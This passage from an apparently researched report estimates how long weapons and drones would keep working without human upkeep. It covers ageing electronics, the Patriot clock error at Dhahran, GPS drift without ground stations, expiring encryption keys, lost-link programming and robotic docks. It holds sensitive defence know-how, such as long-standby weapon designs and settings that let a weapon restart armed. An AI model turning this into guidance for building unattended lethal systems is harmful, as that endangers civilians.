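Very little of the missile is that old. Around the 2000s, contractors replaced the guidance electronics and the propellant in the old motors. The Air Force has also chosen a supplier for new batteries with a 20-year shelf life (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Air Force picks EaglePicher for batteries with 20-year shelf life*). Maintenance teams visit the silos, where the missile's gyroscopes spin constantly while it is on alert. Officers have to launch the Minuteman III, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it shows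 how much work a ready missile can need.

The Air Force once expected the missile to last until 2036, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. After delays to its replacement, the programme office concluded that keeping it in service until 2050 was feasible. GAO (2025) warned that running it for that long carries risks. Spare parts are becoming scarce, and diodes, resistors and capacitors are deteriorating. Crews fire several unarmed missiles a year to check that the rest still work, and a later GAO report says that the Air Force will have to manage the supply of parts for these tests carefully.

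Without people, a Minuteman III would go off alert when its silo lost power, probably within days or weeks. Its motors could remain able to fire for decades afterwards.

### Guns that stay switched on

An air defence gun such as the Phalanx has to keep its radar and computers running while on standby, so it needs constant power and cooling, unlike a missile stored in a sealed tube.

Suppose the gun draws 15 kW while searching. A diesel generator would burn about 100 litres a day to supply the 360 kWh this requires, so a 10,000-litre tank would last about 100 days. The generator would probably fail sooner because, like the ship engines described earlier, it needs regular oil changes, and the first would be overdue after ten days to six weeks. On a ship, the gun also depends on the ship's power and cooling, and thus on a crowded engine room designed for a crew.

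The gun itself would also age. The tubes that generate power in many older radars last for some thousands of hours, and 5,000 hours is about seven months of continuous searching. Salt collects on the mounting, and the barrels need cleaning. Navies don't routinely publish failure rates for these guns, so there is no good figure for how long one would last on a perfect power supply. Sailors test them frequently, which suggests that navies don't expect them to work unattended for months.

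A gun might also be in the wrong mode when its crew left. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was in standby mode and never fired. An abandoned gun in that mode would not fire even while it still had power.

Sentry guns that use cameras need much less power. If the cameras and computer draw 50 W, they use 1.2 kWh a day, which about 1.5 m² of solar panel can supply under the earlier assumptions about sunlight. In Kyiv in December, the same gun would need more than 8 m² of panel, free of snow. With a lithium iron phosphate battery good for 2,000 cycles, the power supply might last five years.

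The camera may fail before that. Long-range thermal cameras cool their detectors with a small mechanical cooler, which typically wears out after around 10,000 hours, or 14 months of continuous use. Shorter-range cameras have no cooler and can last for many years, so a cheap sentry gun watching 500 metres of ground could well outlast an expensive one watching five kilometres. Either kind of camera would need its window cleaned, and grease and damp would eventually jam the gun or its mounting.

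South Korea tried sentry robots at a guard post on its border in 2010, and Israel has used remote-controlled gun towers along the Gaza fence for years. Neither government has published reliability figures. The best-known failure of such guns was caused by an attack rather than age, when Hamas used small drones on 7 October 2023 to drop explosives on the Israeli towers and their communications equipment.

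### How electronics age

Chips wear very little while switched off. When a transistor is on, electric fields and current slowly damage its insulation and wiring, and designers typically allow for about ten years of continuous use. Chips with very fine features tend to have less margin. A weapon that is switched off 99% of the time would take centuries to use up that allowance, so something else will stop it first.

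Electrolytic capacitors, the small metal cans that smooth the current in power supplies, contain a liquid that slowly escapes through a rubber seal. A common rating is 2,000 hours at 105 °C. By the rule that life doubles with every 10 °C drop in temperature, the same part should last 128,000 hours, or nearly 15 years, at 45 °C. If a capacitor goes without voltage for several years, its insulating film gets thinner, and full voltage may then destroy it. A technician can prevent this by raising the voltage gradually, but a machine that starts on a timer usually applies full voltage at once.

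Solder joints crack because a chip and its circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up. The number of temperature swings a joint survives depends roughly on the inverse square of the size of the swing. A joint that survived 1,000 swings of 100 °C in a laboratory would therefore survive about 25,000 swings of 20 °C, or 68 years of daily swings in a shed. In a steel box in the desert, which might warm and cool by 50 °C a day, it would last 11 years. If a device in the shed warmed itself by 20 °C every hour, the joint would reach 25,000 swings in under three years.

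Tin whiskers are thin metal crystals that grow out of tin plating, with or without power, and cause short circuits. They can appear within weeks or after many years, and nobody can reliably predict when. In 2005 one shut down a reactor at the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut. NASA's list of whisker failures also includes parts from Phoenix and Patriot missiles. A little lead in the plating mostly prevents them, but European rules have kept lead out of most consumer electronics since 2006. Military equipment is exempt, but many military drones use consumer parts.

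Flash memory stores a program as electric charge in tiny cells, and the charge leaks. The makers of some simple control chips promise that data will last 20 years at 85 °C or 100 years at 25 °C. Software that recognises targets needs much more space, so it is normally stored in denser memory, where each cell holds less charge and has to distinguish more levels of it. The industry standard for consumer drives requires a worn-out drive to keep its data for only a year without power at 30 °C. A drive that has seen little use should keep its data far longer, perhaps ten years or more. Still, the program in a 1990s missile will probably last longer than the one in a new autonomous drone.

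Damp is the worst of these for anything outdoors. One widely used formula makes the life of a chip package inversely proportional to about the cube of the relative humidity, so a circuit at 85% lasts roughly a tenth as long as one at 40%. If water condenses on a powered board, metal can dissolve and grow into threads between the tracks, which may short the board within days. Coating the board helps a great deal. Leaving it switched on can also help, since a warm circuit stays dry, so a sentry gun in a rainforest might wear out more slowly if it were never turned off.

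### Devices built to lie dormant

DARPA has worked on machines that would stay dormant for years and then operate on demand. Under its Upward Falling Payloads programme, it planned to leave containers on the deep-ocean floor, each holding a drone or other equipment. On a remote signal, a container would rise and release its contents at the surface.

Nearly half of the world's ocean is more than 4 km deep, according to DARPA's *Upward Falling Payloads*, so an enemy would struggle to find the containers or bring them up. The deep sea is also a good place to store electronics. There is no sunlight or frost, few barnacles grow there, and the water stays just above freezing, which makes chemical ageing more than three times slower than at 20 °C. But the container would have to withstand about 600 atmospheres of pressure at 6 km, the depth from which one contractor hoped to launch.

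The first phase paid for more than ten studies. In the second, contractors built and tested parts at sea, with two sizes of drone and a kite as payloads. Jontz (2016), in *Falling Up From the Ocean Floor*, quoted the programme manager, Jeffrey Krolik, as saying there would be no weapons "of any kind" on the seabed. He also said engineers still had to find a power source that could keep the container listening for years and then raise it. Jontz put the cost at $22 million, while Washington Business Journal's *From undersea drones to $1M satellite launches* (2016) gave a budget of $63 million over four years. The lower figure may cover only part of the work.

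DARPA planned demonstrations of complete systems at sea, but it doesn't seem to have published the results, and there is no public sign that the Navy put the containers into service. A related programme, Hydra, was developing pods for shallower coastal waters. By 2016 its engineers had flown the drone and sent its capsule up through the water, according to DARPA's budget document *Network-Centric Warfare Technology* (2017). They planned to launch a drone from under water the next year. The budget fell from $32.7 million in 2017 to $7.6 million in 2018, with more tests at sea still planned. It is also unclear what happened to Hydra after that.

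Both sets of pods needed somebody to call them up. With no operator, they would have stayed where they were until they leaked.

N-ZERO, another DARPA programme, aimed to cut the power that a device uses while it waits. Most unattended sensors run constantly and drain their batteries processing irrelevant signals, so they last for weeks or months. DARPA wanted sensors that use less than 10 nanowatts while they sleep and wake only when the right signal arrives. At that rate, a common coin cell, which holds about 0.7 Wh, would in theory last nearly 8,000 years.

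DARPA (2017) announced that a team at Northeastern University had built a tiny switch that needs no standby power. Infrared light at the wavelength of interest heats part of the switch until it closes a circuit. The target supplies the energy, as a footstep does for a landmine.

DARPA's N-ZERO programme ended in May 2020, according to arduinoa2z's blog post *DARPA’s N-ZERO Can Sense with ‘Near-Zero’ Power* (2020). Its researchers estimated that they had extended the life of a sensor on a coin cell from four weeks to as much as four years, the security news site iHLS reported. A 0.7 Wh cell that lasts four years supplies an average of about 20 microwatts, 2,000 times the target for standby. The power beyond standby is used to process and report the signals that wake the sensor.

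A weapon could use the same approach. Five kilograms of non-rechargeable lithium cells hold about 2,000 Wh, enough to run a 1 W listening system for 83 days, which is roughly comparable to the seabed mines described earlier. At 10 milliwatts, the same cells would in theory last 23 years, longer than the shelf life of most such cells. A thermal battery and a sealed missile could remain on standby for about as long. No armed force is known to have fielded such a weapon with sensors from N-ZERO, but it would need no new invention and would probably have the longest standby life of any weapon with software. The main difficulty would be telling a tank from a tractor on 10 milliwatts. The sensor would have to wake a computer that uses more power to check, so the cells would run down much sooner beside a busy road.

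### What fails first in a stored drone

The order of failure below is estimated from how similar parts age in other equipment, because nobody seems to have published a study of which parts of a stored drone fail first. The estimate assumes a small armed quadcopter with a rechargeable battery, switched off on a shelf.

| Part | What goes wrong | Dry, cool shed | Hot, damp shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechargeable battery | Loses capacity, or drains too far to recharge | 2 to 10 years | 1 to 3 years |
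| Motor grease, rubber mounts, glue | Dry out, harden or let go | 5 to 20 years | 3 to 10 years |
| Memory holding the software | Charge leaks away | 10 years or more | 5 years or more |
| Capacitors in the motor controllers | Dry out, or fail at switch-on | 15 years or more | 5 to 10 years |
| Connectors and camera | Corrode, or the lens fogs and grows mould | 20 years or more | 1 to 5 years |
| Frame, propellers, motor windings | Turn brittle or corrode | Decades | 10 years or more |
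| Explosive in the grenade | Breaks down | Decades | Decades |

The battery fails first in both storage conditions, and much sooner than the other parts if someone left it plugged in. In the damp shed, the connectors and camera fail next.

The battery is also the easiest part to replace. The drone may well fly after eight years in a dry shed if someone fits a fresh battery of the right voltage.

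## Software, keys, satellite signals and lost links

A drone that flies again after eight years in storage starts up with eight-year-old software. It may need satellite signals to navigate, which people on the ground have to keep accurate, and its software may make it wait for an operator who no longer exists. The software is part of the weapon and can fail on its own, but satellite positioning, encryption keys, mains power and radio links come from outside and stop when the people who provide them stop, even if the weapon is still in good condition.

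### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot air defence battery protecting the air base there did not engage the Scud. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and by then its radar was searching in the wrong place.

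The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment someone switched it on. To predict where a missile would be next, it had to turn this count into seconds, which meant multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. There are 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, so

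3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

A Scud flies more than half a kilometre in that time. Once the radar had spotted a likely Scud, the computer calculated a "range gate", the area of sky where the missile should appear next, and the radar ignored everything outside it. The table shows how the error grew. Israeli data had shown a 20% shift in the gate after eight hours. If that 20% was the 55 m in the table, the gate was about 275 m across, and the last column is calculated from that width.

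| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The Army's project office said that a Patriot would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%, which means after about 20 hours. (The 687 m implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the Mach 5 that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 m, still twice the width of the gate.)

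The prediction depends on the time between two radar readings, so the same clock error in both should nearly cancel. Robert Skeel, a numerical analyst, explained in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the software and not others, so the two errors no longer matched.

The Army had the Israeli data on 11 February. Officials assumed that nobody else ran a Patriot for eight hours at a stretch, because its designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, operators could have reset the clock to zero by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting it every eight hours would have taken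 less than five minutes a day.

An abandoned Patriot of that era, with power and in automatic mode, would have lost the ability to track Scuds within a day with nobody to restart it. But the range gate shifts in proportion to the target's speed. If the gate was the same size for aircraft, the battery would have taken nearly a week to lose track of an airliner flying at 250 metres per second. For most of that week, it could have shot down airliners but not Scuds.

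### Counters that run out

The Patriot's clock went wrong gradually, but other clocks fail suddenly when a counter runs out of digits and returns to its lowest value, like the odometer in an old car.

| What the counter holds | When it runs out | Known or expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds since start-up, in 32 binary digits | After 49.7 days | Computers running Windows 95 could freeze |
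| Hundredths of a second since start-up, in 31 digits | After 248.6 days | A Boeing 787 could lose its main electrical power |
| GPS week number, in 10 digits | Every 19.6 years, next in November 2038 | New York City's municipal wireless network failed in April 2019 |
| Seconds since 1970, in 31 digits | 19 January 2038 | Machines that nobody has updated will read the date as 1901 |

The Boeing 787's backup generators would not have protected it from this fault, because all four main generator control units would have shut down together after about eight months if mechanics had switched them on at the same time. Boeing found the fault in a laboratory, and in 2015 the American aviation regulator told airlines to cut the power at regular intervals. An airliner is unlikely to go eight months without being switched off, but an abandoned sentry gun powered by a solar panel might.

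A GPS receiver that gets the week wrong may still find its position but report a date that is off by nearly twenty years. Anything that relies on the date, such as a check on whether an encryption key is still valid, can then fail.

Few weapons abandoned today would still be running in 2038. Sealed missiles and long-lived listening devices of the kind DARPA's sleeping sensors would make possible are the most likely to still have working electronics then.

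### What a restart can fix

Many machines restart themselves. A small timer circuit, which engineers call a watchdog, waits for a regular signal from the main program and restarts the computer if the signal stops. This clears frozen programs, memory that has slowly filled up and errors that grow with running time, like the Patriot's. If the software crashes every so often and a restart usually works, then

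mean time to a permanent stop = mean time between crashes ÷ share of crashes that a restart can't fix

If a robot's software crashes every 200 hours and a restart fails to fix one crash in 100, the robot will run for about 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, before a crash stops it for good. If restarts fail one time in ten, it will run for about 2,000 hours, or 83 days. The restart failure rate therefore matters as much as the crash rate.

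Restarting doesn't help when the cause of a fault remains. In February 2007, the navigation computers on a group of F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan failed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. The pilots couldn't reset them and followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Engineers supplied a correction within days. Calendar faults also return after every restart, as do faults in the stored program, which ageing memory chips eventually cause.

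Restarting can also do harm. In January 2004 NASA's rover Spirit, Opportunity's twin, restarted itself dozens of times because of a fault in how it managed its flash memory. The restarts kept it awake at night and drained its batteries until engineers commanded it to start without using that memory. A robot with the same fault and nobody to send that command would have drained its battery and stopped.

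Someone also has to decide whether an armed machine should restart ready to fire. A cautious designer would make it wait for a person to arm it after each restart, so without people its operating life would end at the first crash, even though everything in it still worked. Armies don't publish these settings, which may affect how long a weapon keeps working more than the crash rate does.

### Targets that no longer look the same

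Software that recognises targets doesn't wear out, but it can become less accurate as the targets and the background change. According to US Army figures reported by Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding targets in images, managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. A weapon's accuracy might recover when the snow melts, but changes to the vehicles last longer. Since 2024 Russian crews have driven tanks under large sheds of welded metal to protect them from drones, and software trained on pictures of ordinary tanks would have had trouble recognising these.

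Recognition software can fail by missing real targets, which makes the weapon less dangerous to people nearby. It can also mistake other things for targets, and the weapon then uses up its ammunition on them, like the sentry gun that fires at deer. If fog, snow or a dirty window made such mistakes ten times as common, the gun would run out of ammunition in a tenth of the time.

After a collapse, most tanks would be abandoned. Anti-tank drones with cameras that identify targets by shape would still recognize them, so a swarm might use itself up attacking them. Heat-seeking weapons would mostly fail to detect them because their engines would be cold.

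### How often drones need new software

Ukraine has the most experience of how quickly drones become outdated. In June 2025 the British government announced a deal to share Ukrainian designs and said that drone technology in Ukraine was evolving every six weeks on average. That figure comes from a press release and covers radios and airframes as well as software, and there are few firm counts of software releases, but it fits an earlier measurement. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wrote in testimony to Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, was 70% effective when Ukraine first used it and 6% effective six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming.

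Missile defence software goes out of date just as quickly. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine had intercepted 37% of Russian ballistic missiles in August and 6% in September. Officials thought that Russia had altered the missiles to swerve in the last seconds of flight, which Patriot's software was not written to handle. Ukraine may also have had fewer interceptors to fire, so the software probably doesn't account for the whole drop. In 1991 the US Army changed Patriot's software six times in about six months to deal with Scuds, which were not designed to dodge.

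If its software needs a round of changes every six weeks, a drone that loses its programmers is four rounds behind after six months. This matters a great deal if the enemy is still there, because nearly all of the changes respond to the enemy's new jamming frequencies, decoys and missile paths. If the enemy has collapsed too, nobody is running the jammers that made Excalibur miss, and the shell would work about as well as it did at first, for as long as GPS stayed accurate. The seasons, overgrown roads and old bugs would still cause problems, but none of these requires a new version every six weeks. A drone in an empty country might keep working for years on the software it had.

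### GPS without its ground stations

A GPS receiver works out its position from its distance to several satellites. To measure those distances, it needs each satellite's position and clock time, which the satellites broadcast. The American crews who run the system calculate these values and send them up to the satellites. In April 2026 the U.S. Space Force (2026) had 32 satellites in service, with control centres in Colorado and California and four ground antennas. Normally each satellite gets new data at least once a day, so the data is never more than 26 hours old, according to Inside GNSS's *How can the parameters given in the most recent GPS Standard Positioning*.

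*GPS SPS Performance Analysis 2024* (2026) found that, with fresh data, the error in the distance to a satellite was under 0.93 m for 95% of the time in 2024. Without new uploads, the satellites' predictions of their orbits and clocks become less accurate. Clock errors matter most because a receiver converts time into distance at the speed of light. An error of a millionth of a second puts the distance out by 300 m. The American government promises only that the error will stay within 388 m at 14 days after the last upload. No satellite in service went that long without an upload in 2024, so nobody could check this limit that year.

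In the one real test, controllers left a newly launched GPS satellite without uploads for 62 days, from 31 July to 30 September 2020. *GPS SPS Performance Analysis 2020* reports that the satellite's error was under 388 m on day 14, and warns against applying the result to the whole system. Controllers had little time to tune the new satellite's clock before the test, so a satellite with a well-tuned clock would probably do better. The satellite was also of the latest type, which predicts its own path, whereas older satellites repeat predictions that ground controllers calculated in advance.

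The GPS satellites now in orbit can provide positions for at least 60 days without contact from the ground, according to Anthony (2022), *NAVSTAR GPS Space Segment / Navigation User Interfaces*, a notice of changes to the technical specification. For the oldest type, this depends on the satellite's memory, and the notice deletes a remark that the contract had required only 14 days. The wording it replaces also gave the position error for types since retired as 425 m after about 14 days and 10 km after 180. A smooth curve through those two figures gives about 2.5 km at 60 days. The error should be smaller with newer clocks, but the old figures are the only published forecast that extends past the first two weeks.

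Two weeks without uploads would therefore make GPS useless for hitting a building. A ship could still use it to cross an ocean, and a long-range drone aimed at the centre of a large city would still hit the city after two months. Weapons with a camera or radar for the final approach could tolerate a larger GPS error, as long as the target was in the sensor's view when they arrived.

The satellites would keep transmitting long after their data became useless. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Positioning System* lists six satellites that are still active, though the Air Force launched them between 1997 and 2004 with a design life of 7.5 years. The satellites might also transmit errors that nobody corrects. According to the *2020 SPS performance standard* (2020), a satellite takes itself out of service after certain faults, but controllers have to remove it manually after others. Receivers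 can reject a satellite whose data doesn't match the rest, but this works badly when all of them are drifting.

Europe's Galileo satellite service was unavailable for about six days in July 2019, although the satellites were still broadcasting. A fault in its control centres on the ground had stopped it from refreshing the data.

Many weapons don't need satellite navigation. Landmines, sentry guns and Phalanx don't move by themselves. Harpy homes on radar, and some cruise missiles and camera-guided Ukrainian drones compare the ground below with a stored map. Ballistic missiles work out their position by measuring their own acceleration from launch. Aircraft do this too, with an error that grows by about a nautical mile per hour, but the cheap sensors in a small drone can be hundreds of metres out within minutes. Drones that steer by stored pictures may struggle in winter if the pictures date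 from summer.

### Encryption keys

Armed forces encrypt their radio links and change the keys on a schedule, often every day or every week, so that a captured radio soon becomes useless. Units that run out of keys can't communicate with units that have new ones. Two machines with the same old keys might still communicate with each other if their software doesn't check the date.

GPS has an encrypted signal for military receivers, which need current keys to use it. The *2020 SPS performance standard* describes an open signal for everyone else. A weapon without current keys loses the encrypted signal's protection against fake signals but may still be able to navigate with the open signal, unless its designers barred it from doing so.

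Expired keys make some weapons more dangerous to their own side. Military aircraft identify themselves by answering a coded radio query, and the codes change frequently. An air defence gun left in automatic mode with last month's codes would get no valid answer from friendly aircraft and could fire on them. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the aircraft's identification system had probably failed. The battery's software had also classed the Tornado as an incoming missile.

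Keys and certificates (digital documents that prove who sent a message) can also expire by accident. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of customers of the British network O2 for most of a day. Engineers fixed it with an update. A drone that accepts only commands with a valid certificate would have the same problem, and an abandoned one would get no update.

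A designer could use key expiry on purpose to disarm weapons. If a weapon could arm only with a key less than 30 days old, losing whoever issued the keys would disarm it within a month, without a signal from anyone. The weapon would need a reliable clock, since a machine that loses the date when its battery goes flat may accept an old key again. Designers also have a reason to avoid key expiry, because an enemy who stopped the delivery of keys would disarm the whole force.

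### The F-35 and its thirty days

In discussions of how far modern weapons depend on their makers, people often bring up the claim that the F-35, an American stealth fighter that many allies fly, can last only 30 days away from its computer network. The F-35 has a pilot and so isn't autonomous, but future uncrewed aircraft may have similar logistics.

The network, called ALIS, handles mission planning, maintenance and the supply of parts, according to GAO. Defense News' *Could connectivity failure ground F-35?* (2016) explains the 30 days. Dave Scott of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, said a squadron's own server could work alone and store data for about 30 days before connecting to the national one. The Pentagon gave the same figure for the whole fleet, with mechanics recording their work offline in the meantime. Auditors worried that the central servers had no backup, so one failure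 could take every F-35 offline. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the programme, denied this. General Ellen Pawlikowski, whose command looked after the Air Force's equipment, said she could fuel and fly the aircraft without ALIS, and replace a part if she had one, but needed the network to order another.

The 30 days therefore describe how long a squadron's records can wait, not a timer in the aircraft. Mechanics who kept paper records could probably keep working longer, though an Air Force wing commander quoted in Defense Daily's *U.S. Air Force F-35 Wing Commander Makes Pitch for Help from Industry* listed reliability while disconnected from ALIS as a problem to solve.

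No later official figure seems to have replaced it. The Pentagon has been moving to a successor called ODIN, whose smaller squadron servers were designed to run the old ALIS software as well, according to Edwards Air Force Base. In March 2025, when some allies feared that Washington could disable their aircraft, the F-35 programme office said "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (2025) argued in effect that none was needed, because a country cut off from parts and data could keep only some of its jets flying, and only for a time. This matches what happened to Afghanistan's Black Hawks.

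A lack of software updates need not stop an aircraft from flying. TWZ's *F-35 software could be jailbroken like an iPhone* notes that nearly all F-35s get their updates through the network and that operators can change very little themselves. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, found that the latest versions were so unstable that the programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025, but the jets kept flying. The library of enemy radar signals that the aircraft uses to identify the radars detecting it goes out of date faster. Like drone software, it ages mainly because the enemy is active.

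### Remote computing and mains power

Some weapons rely on computers elsewhere to find their targets. A cheap drone can send its video to a computer in a truck or a data centre, which identifies targets and sends back instructions. Without the connection, the drone can film but cannot find targets. On 24 July 2025 Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian units rely on, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours because of an internal software fault, although the satellites themselves were undamaged. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front.

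The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that designers are moving the computing on board so that drones no longer need the network. The onboard computer adds weight and uses battery charge.

The data centres and the ground antennas also need mains power. A grid has to match supply to demand every second, and when it can't, automatic switches disconnect customers and generators to protect the equipment. Sometimes the disconnections spread. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds, and operators took until the next morning to restore most of it. In August 2003 a software fault disabled the alarms at a utility in Ohio, so its staff didn't notice that power lines were sagging into trees. The failures spread, and 50 million people lost power.

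No country has ever left a power grid to run without staff, so how long one would last is a guess. Coal plants would stop first, because the bunkers that feed their boilers hold roughly a day's coal and people have to refill them from the yard. Gas plants could run for longer, until pipeline pressure fell too low. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically if they lose their connection to the outside grid. Hydroelectric dams might run for weeks or months, but each plant that stops makes it harder to balance supply and demand on the rest of the grid, and most regions would probably lose power within a few days. Data centres and control stations would then rely on backup generators, which usually have fuel for a few more days.

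Solar panels may not keep a charging dock running after the grid fails. Ordinary inverters, which connect panels to the grid, shut off when the grid does so that they can't electrocute repair crews. A solar-powered dock needs an inverter that can work without the grid, or a design that doesn't use one.

### When the link goes dead

Lost-link behaviour is what designers program an uncrewed system to do when it loses contact with its operators. The common choices lead to very different outcomes if contact never resumes.

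| Programmed response | What it requires | What is left if nobody ever reconnects |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Its own position and that of its base | An armed drone at an empty base, on standby until its battery dies |
| Land at once | Flat ground | A live munition wherever it came down |
| Circle and wait | Fuel | A crash when the fuel runs out, after about 27 hours at most for a Reaper |
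| Destroy itself | A working fuze and charge | Wreckage, or unexploded ordnance if the charge fails |
| Carry on | Software that can find targets, and permission to fire | Attacks until fuel, ammunition or a part runs out |

Drones don't always carry out their programmed response to a lost link. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone, the Fire Scout, lost its link on a test flight in Maryland. It should have flown back to its airfield, but a software fault prevented this, and it entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. A year earlier the US Air Force had shot down one of its own Reapers over Afghanistan because it had stopped responding and was heading for the border.

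Under the American directive, a weapon that can't finish an attack within its limits must break off or ask an operator. A weapon that has lost its link can't ask, so it must break off. The rule doesn't specify whether it should then fly home, land or wait, and American doctrine doesn't prescribe one response for every weapon.

Recent military writing tends to favour letting weapons continue with reduced powers. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argued for this in detail in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He proposed that a weapon should lose permission to attack as soon as the evidence behind that permission fails, such as when it loses its link or position. It could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. Permission to attack would return slowly, after a period of good sensor readings, an independent check or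 new confirmation from an operator. If it returned immediately, an enemy could control when the weapon was allowed to fire by switching a jammer on and off. An earlier article for the same institute, from 2025, argued for giving machines a version of the commander's intent so that they could continue useful missions after losing contact.

Jamming gives armies a reason to let drones continue their missions after losing contact. If every drone turns back when it loses its link, an enemy can protect a town by leaving a jammer on. Landing is worse, because the enemy may pick up the drone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that software that steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight could raise the hit rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need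 fewer than one and a half drones per hit instead of nearly seven. An army under that pressure is unlikely to choose the setting that sends its drones home.

Oktenli answers the worry about safe havens by arguing that a weapon with full powers and bad information "simply converts uncertainty into permission" and doesn't defeat the jammer. He is surely right about the risk to civilians, but an army that is losing may accept that risk. Even Oktenli would let a weapon keep attacking some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agreed.

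A weapon's software receives no signal whether its link is jammed or its operators are gone. It can distinguish the two only by how long the silence lasts, because jamming often ends within minutes or hours. A designer could therefore program a drone to carry on for an hour after losing contact and then stop for good, which would keep it working through most jamming and still limit what it did after a collapse. Turchin's ten-hour cut-off would work this way. But a robot that guards an isolated position for weeks can't have a one-hour limit, and it is the kind of weapon most likely to outlast its crew.

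A weapon that loses permission to attack after a collapse will never regain it if its rules require a new message from an operator. If its rules require only good sensor readings, the weapon may stop attacking in a snowstorm and start again in spring.

### Which dependency fails first

When an enemy surrounds a unit, the unit usually loses its radio link first, within minutes, because the enemy is close enough to jam it. Satellite positioning may fail in the same area at the same time, even though the satellites still work. The unit's cryptographic keys stop working when the current set expires, unless it received later ones in advance. Weapons that can operate without a link keep fighting, but their software becomes outdated within weeks.

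If one country's supply chain collapses, it probably loses remote computing and its own communications network first. If the people who run the grid are gone too, backup power may keep both running for a few days. Keys run out next, within days or weeks, since only that government issues them. GPS keeps working for everybody unless the country is the United States. If it is, weapons everywhere that use GPS alone become steadily less accurate over the following weeks, while receivers that can also use Galileo or China's BeiDou are barely affected. Outdated software does the most damage when only one country's supply chain collapses, because the enemy's programmers are still working.

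If nobody were left anywhere, mains power would fail first, probably within days, and data centres and satellite ground stations would shut down once their backup fuel ran out. All the satellite navigation systems would then drift. By the second week GPS would be too inaccurate to guide a weapon to a building, and after two months or more it might give no usable position at all. Expired keys would hardly matter, because there would be nobody to communicate with, and nobody would be jamming signals. None of this would affect a camera-guided sentry gun with its own solar panel. It would probably run until its software first crashed, and after that it would work as a weapon only if somebody had set it to restart armed.

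## Machines that maintain other machines

A sentry gun with its own solar panel would last longer if something wiped its window, cleared jammed rounds and armed it again after each restart. A person could do this in a few minutes. The estimates so far are mostly for weapons that get no such upkeep, but machines already do some of the work of soldiers and mechanics. Recharging is the easiest job to give them, and making new parts is the hardest.

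### Recharging, refuelling and rearming

In autumn 2026 the Chinese drone maker DJI launched a dock that changes a drone's battery in 25 seconds. The drone can take off again within 45 seconds of landing, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI’s first battery-swapping dock gets drones recharged and back in the air*. FutureFive's *DJI launches new Dock 4 with 25-second battery swap* (2026) reports that the dock preheats its batteries in severe cold and works from −40 °C to 50 °C.

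The batteries still set a limit. DJI rates each pack for 400 cycles, and a drone flying around the clock would use about one charge an hour, so three packs in rotation would reach their combined 1,200 rated cycles after 50 days. At one flight a day, the packs would last over three years unless they degraded with age sooner. Somebody then has to bring new packs. If the grid fails, the dock can still swap in packs it has already charged, but it can't charge any more.

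Armed forces are starting to buy docks. Skydio (2026), an American drone maker, announced an order worth more than $9 million for docks and drones to guard US airbases in the Middle East. The drones take off within 20 seconds of an alert, and one operator manages several of them at once. The drones carry cameras, and people at the base decide what to do about an intruder.

Refuelling is further behind. When the uncrewed ship Defiant was tested in 2025, people on the other vessel still had to connect the refuelling probe. Aerial refuelling is at a similar stage. In 2015 a US Navy drone, the X-47B, took fuel in flight from a crewed tanker, and in 2021 a prototype of the Navy's MQ-25 drone gave fuel to a piloted fighter. No air force seems to have announced a transfer with nobody aboard either aircraft.

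The nearest thing to automatic rearming in 2026 was a drone delivery system that TB2 Aerospace (2026), a company in Colorado, demonstrated to the US Air Force. Its drones dropped off 22-pound (10 kg) pods around an airfield, using a docking system that lets a drone find, pick up and release a pod without human help. Ten kilograms of linked ammunition is about 75 rounds, or nine bursts, for a heavy machine gun like the one on the Ukrainian robot. An airman would still have to open the pod, carry the belt to the gun and load it.

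Some armies have automated loading as well. South Korea's K10 ammunition vehicle feeds shells into a howitzer through a conveyor, so the crews can stay inside. But crews drive both vehicles, and soldiers fill the K10 at a depot. The K10 also works with only one family of guns. An army could build a similar machine for sentry guns, but it would have to design the gun, ammunition box and loader together, and maintain the loader too.

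### Swapping, diagnosing and making parts

A robot can replace a part fairly easily if the part is designed for robots to replace. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot, the Walker S2, changing its own battery in about three minutes. The battery slides out of the robot's back into a charging cabinet, but a person would have to open the robot's arm to reach a motor inside the elbow.

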